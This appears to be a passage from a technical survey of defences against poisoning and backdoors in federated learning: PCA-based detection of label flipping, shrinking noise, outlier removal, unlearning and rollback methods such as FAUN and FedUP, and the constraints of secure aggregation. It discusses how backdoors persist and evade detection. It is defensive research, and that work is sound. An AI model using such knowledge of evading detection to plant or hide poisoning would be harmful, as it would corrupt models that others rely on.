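Tolpegin and colleagues proposed a way to identify the clients behind label flipping. In each round, the server calculates the difference between each client's model and the global model, keeping only the parameters connected directly to the output for the class it suspects is under attack. It then puts the differences from many rounds on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The server can then plot each update as a point in two dimensions. If it doesn't know which class is under attack, it repeats the analysis for every class.

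When plotted, honest and malicious updates from rounds 10 to 200 formed visibly separate clusters, with 2 to 20% of clients malicious. They did so even though honest updates change a great deal over that many rounds. This suggests that the method can work both early and late in training, except in the first few rounds.

Tolpegin and colleagues' plots are less informative about how quickly a server could act, because they pool updates from about 190 rounds. With 2% of clients malicious, one of the 50 clients was an attacker, and it would have contributed about 19 of the roughly 950 points. In a single round, the server has only five updates to compare, and usually none from that attacker. Tolpegin and colleagues suggest clustering the updates in each round before averaging them, but they give no error rates.

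The server also has to decide which cluster is malicious. Wei and colleagues explain that the method assumes the smaller cluster is malicious, which could be wrong if malicious clients supply most of the updates. They describe a later defence, STDLens, that also uses changes in the updates over time to identify the malicious cluster, and sets aside updates where the clusters overlap.

### Noise that shrinks during training

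Random noise can weaken poisoning without identifying the attackers. Wei and colleagues tested noise with standard deviation σ × S, where S follows the size of the largest gradient in each batch of training examples, up to a cap, and σ is a multiplier that falls as training continues. They shrank the noise over time because early updates reveal more about clients' private data, and because honest updates become smaller, so constant noise would increasingly obscure them.

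This decreasing noise schedule suits privacy better than defence against late poisoning, because malicious updates do not shrink as honest ones do. If a malicious update has length 1 in every round and the noise falls from 1 to 0.2, the noise is as large as the update at first but only a fifth as large by the end, when the fewest rounds remain to repair the damage.

Wei and colleagues therefore combined the noise with a step that removes outlying updates, which they identified by principal component analysis. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, for the attacked class when 10% of clients were malicious. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct.

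| False label | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, noise | Attack, noise and outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | 97.0 | 44.9 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| Shirt | 92.5 | 51.6 | 82.5 | 86.9 |
| Truck | 88.1 | 50.3 | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| Cat | 78.4 | 40.3 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| Jennifer Aniston | 68.7 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 67.8 |
| Tiger Woods | 70.6 | 51.1 | 60.9 | 67.7 |

Noise alone recovered much of the loss, and outlier removal added 4.3 to 10.3 points. With 5% of clients malicious, outlier removal added 1.5 to 5.6 points. These experiments do not compare early and late attacks, so the weaker protection in late rounds is inferred from the sizes of the updates.

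With no attack, the noise lowered the same scores by 1.2 to 3.6 points. Hu and colleagues also note that adding noise to the global model after averaging often reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Removing poison and rolling back

Excluding a malicious client prevents further poisoning but leaves its earlier updates in the model. *FedTrident* (2026), which studies road-condition classification, proposes subtracting those updates, but acknowledges that this is complicated because each one also influenced all later training.

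In the displacement model, this matters more for early updates because honest training has had more rounds to shrink the displacement. Suppose a malicious update displaced a parameter by 1.0, and 50 clean rounds followed with c at 0.05. Honest training would have reduced the displacement to about 0.08. Subtracting the original 1.0 would then leave the parameter displaced by −0.92, a much larger error than the 0.08 it was meant to fix. After only one clean round, the same subtraction would leave an error of −0.05.

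Another option is to roll back to a global model saved before the attack and continue from there with honest clients. In the 200-round experiments of Wei and colleagues, this would mean repeating 60 rounds after the late attack but all 200 after the early one. Rollback therefore requires the least retraining when poisoning is late, which is also when honest clients have had the least time to repair the damage. But the operator must know when the attack began, and a client identified as malicious at round 190 may have been poisoning the model since round 20.

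Some methods try to reduce the work of retraining. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) describes FedRecover, in which the server restarts training without the malicious clients and uses stored history to estimate the honest clients' updates. The server asks those clients for exact updates only at intervals, to correct its estimates. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes a later method that stores less history and adapts how far it rolls the model back. That method is apparently Crab, one of the methods that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared with their own, FAUN, in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*.

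FAUN starts from the poisoned model. The server averages each malicious client's last ten updates and uses a small clean dataset to adjust the result in the direction that would do the most harm. It subtracts the adjusted result from the global model in each of the first ten recovery rounds, while honest clients continue training. The honest clients then train for another 40 rounds. The table gives the results on MNIST, where six of the 20 clients had been malicious.

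| Method | Rounds | Accuracy after untargeted attack (%) | Backdoor success rate (%) | Accuracy after backdoor attack (%) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 50 | 96.3 | 0.5 | 97.3 | 124 |
| FedRecover | 200 | 92.7 | 0.5 | 90.4 | 744–790 |
| FedEraser | 200 | 95.3 | 1.1 | 91.8 | 490 |
| Crab | 200 | 93.6 | 0.8 | 93.7 | 338–376 |
| Full retraining | 200 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 97.8 | 406 |

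FedRecover and FedEraser, which also relies on stored updates, took longer than retraining from scratch and produced less accurate models. FAUN's accuracy was 0.1 to 2.3 points below retraining's across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news dataset. Zhao and colleagues ran Crab from the beginning of training, so its figures do not show how much a rollback could save. The comparison also omits a run of 50 ordinary clean rounds starting from the poisoned model, which would show how much of FAUN's success came from the subtraction.

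FedUP, a method from Romandini and colleagues, needed fewer rounds still. It compares the average honest model with the average malicious one from the latest round, then zeroes the large weights that differ most between the two. In the main experiments, it zeroed 3 to 12% of the weights in the pruned layers. Honest clients then needed one to four rounds to restore the model's performance, compared with 19 to 75 for full retraining. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most two points. On CIFAR-10, backdoor success fell from 73–93% to 2–5%, close to the level in a retrained model.

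Both methods work best if the server catches the attackers while they are still active. FedUP needs malicious models from the latest round, and FAUN needs recent malicious updates. If an attacker planted a durable backdoor at round 75 and left, the server would have no recent malicious models or updates to compare at round 200. Older stored updates might help, but they would be changes to a very different global model.

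### What secure aggregation rules out

Many of these measures require the server to inspect each client's update, but some systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the clients' combined update. For example, one client can add a secret random number to its update while another subtracts the same number from its own. The server can't read either update alone, but the random numbers cancel in the total. Wei and colleagues note that this kind of protection has little effect on accuracy but requires a lot of communication.

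It rules out Tolpegin and colleagues' plots, *DeFL*, the outlier removal in Wei and colleagues' experiments, and FAUN and FedUP in their published forms. The server can't test a client's own model on validation data either. These checks might still be possible inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from its operator. Wei and colleagues discuss such environments as protection for private data, and warn that they are a heavy burden for clients with limited computing power.

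Clients can still add noise to their own updates, and the server can still train with a vetted group. Because the server has every global model, it can also compare late versions or roll back. But if the operator can't see individual updates, it has to infer when an attack began from changes in the global model. A sudden fall in one class's recall might reveal label flipping, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger might cause no visible change, leaving the operator unable to tell which saved model is safe.
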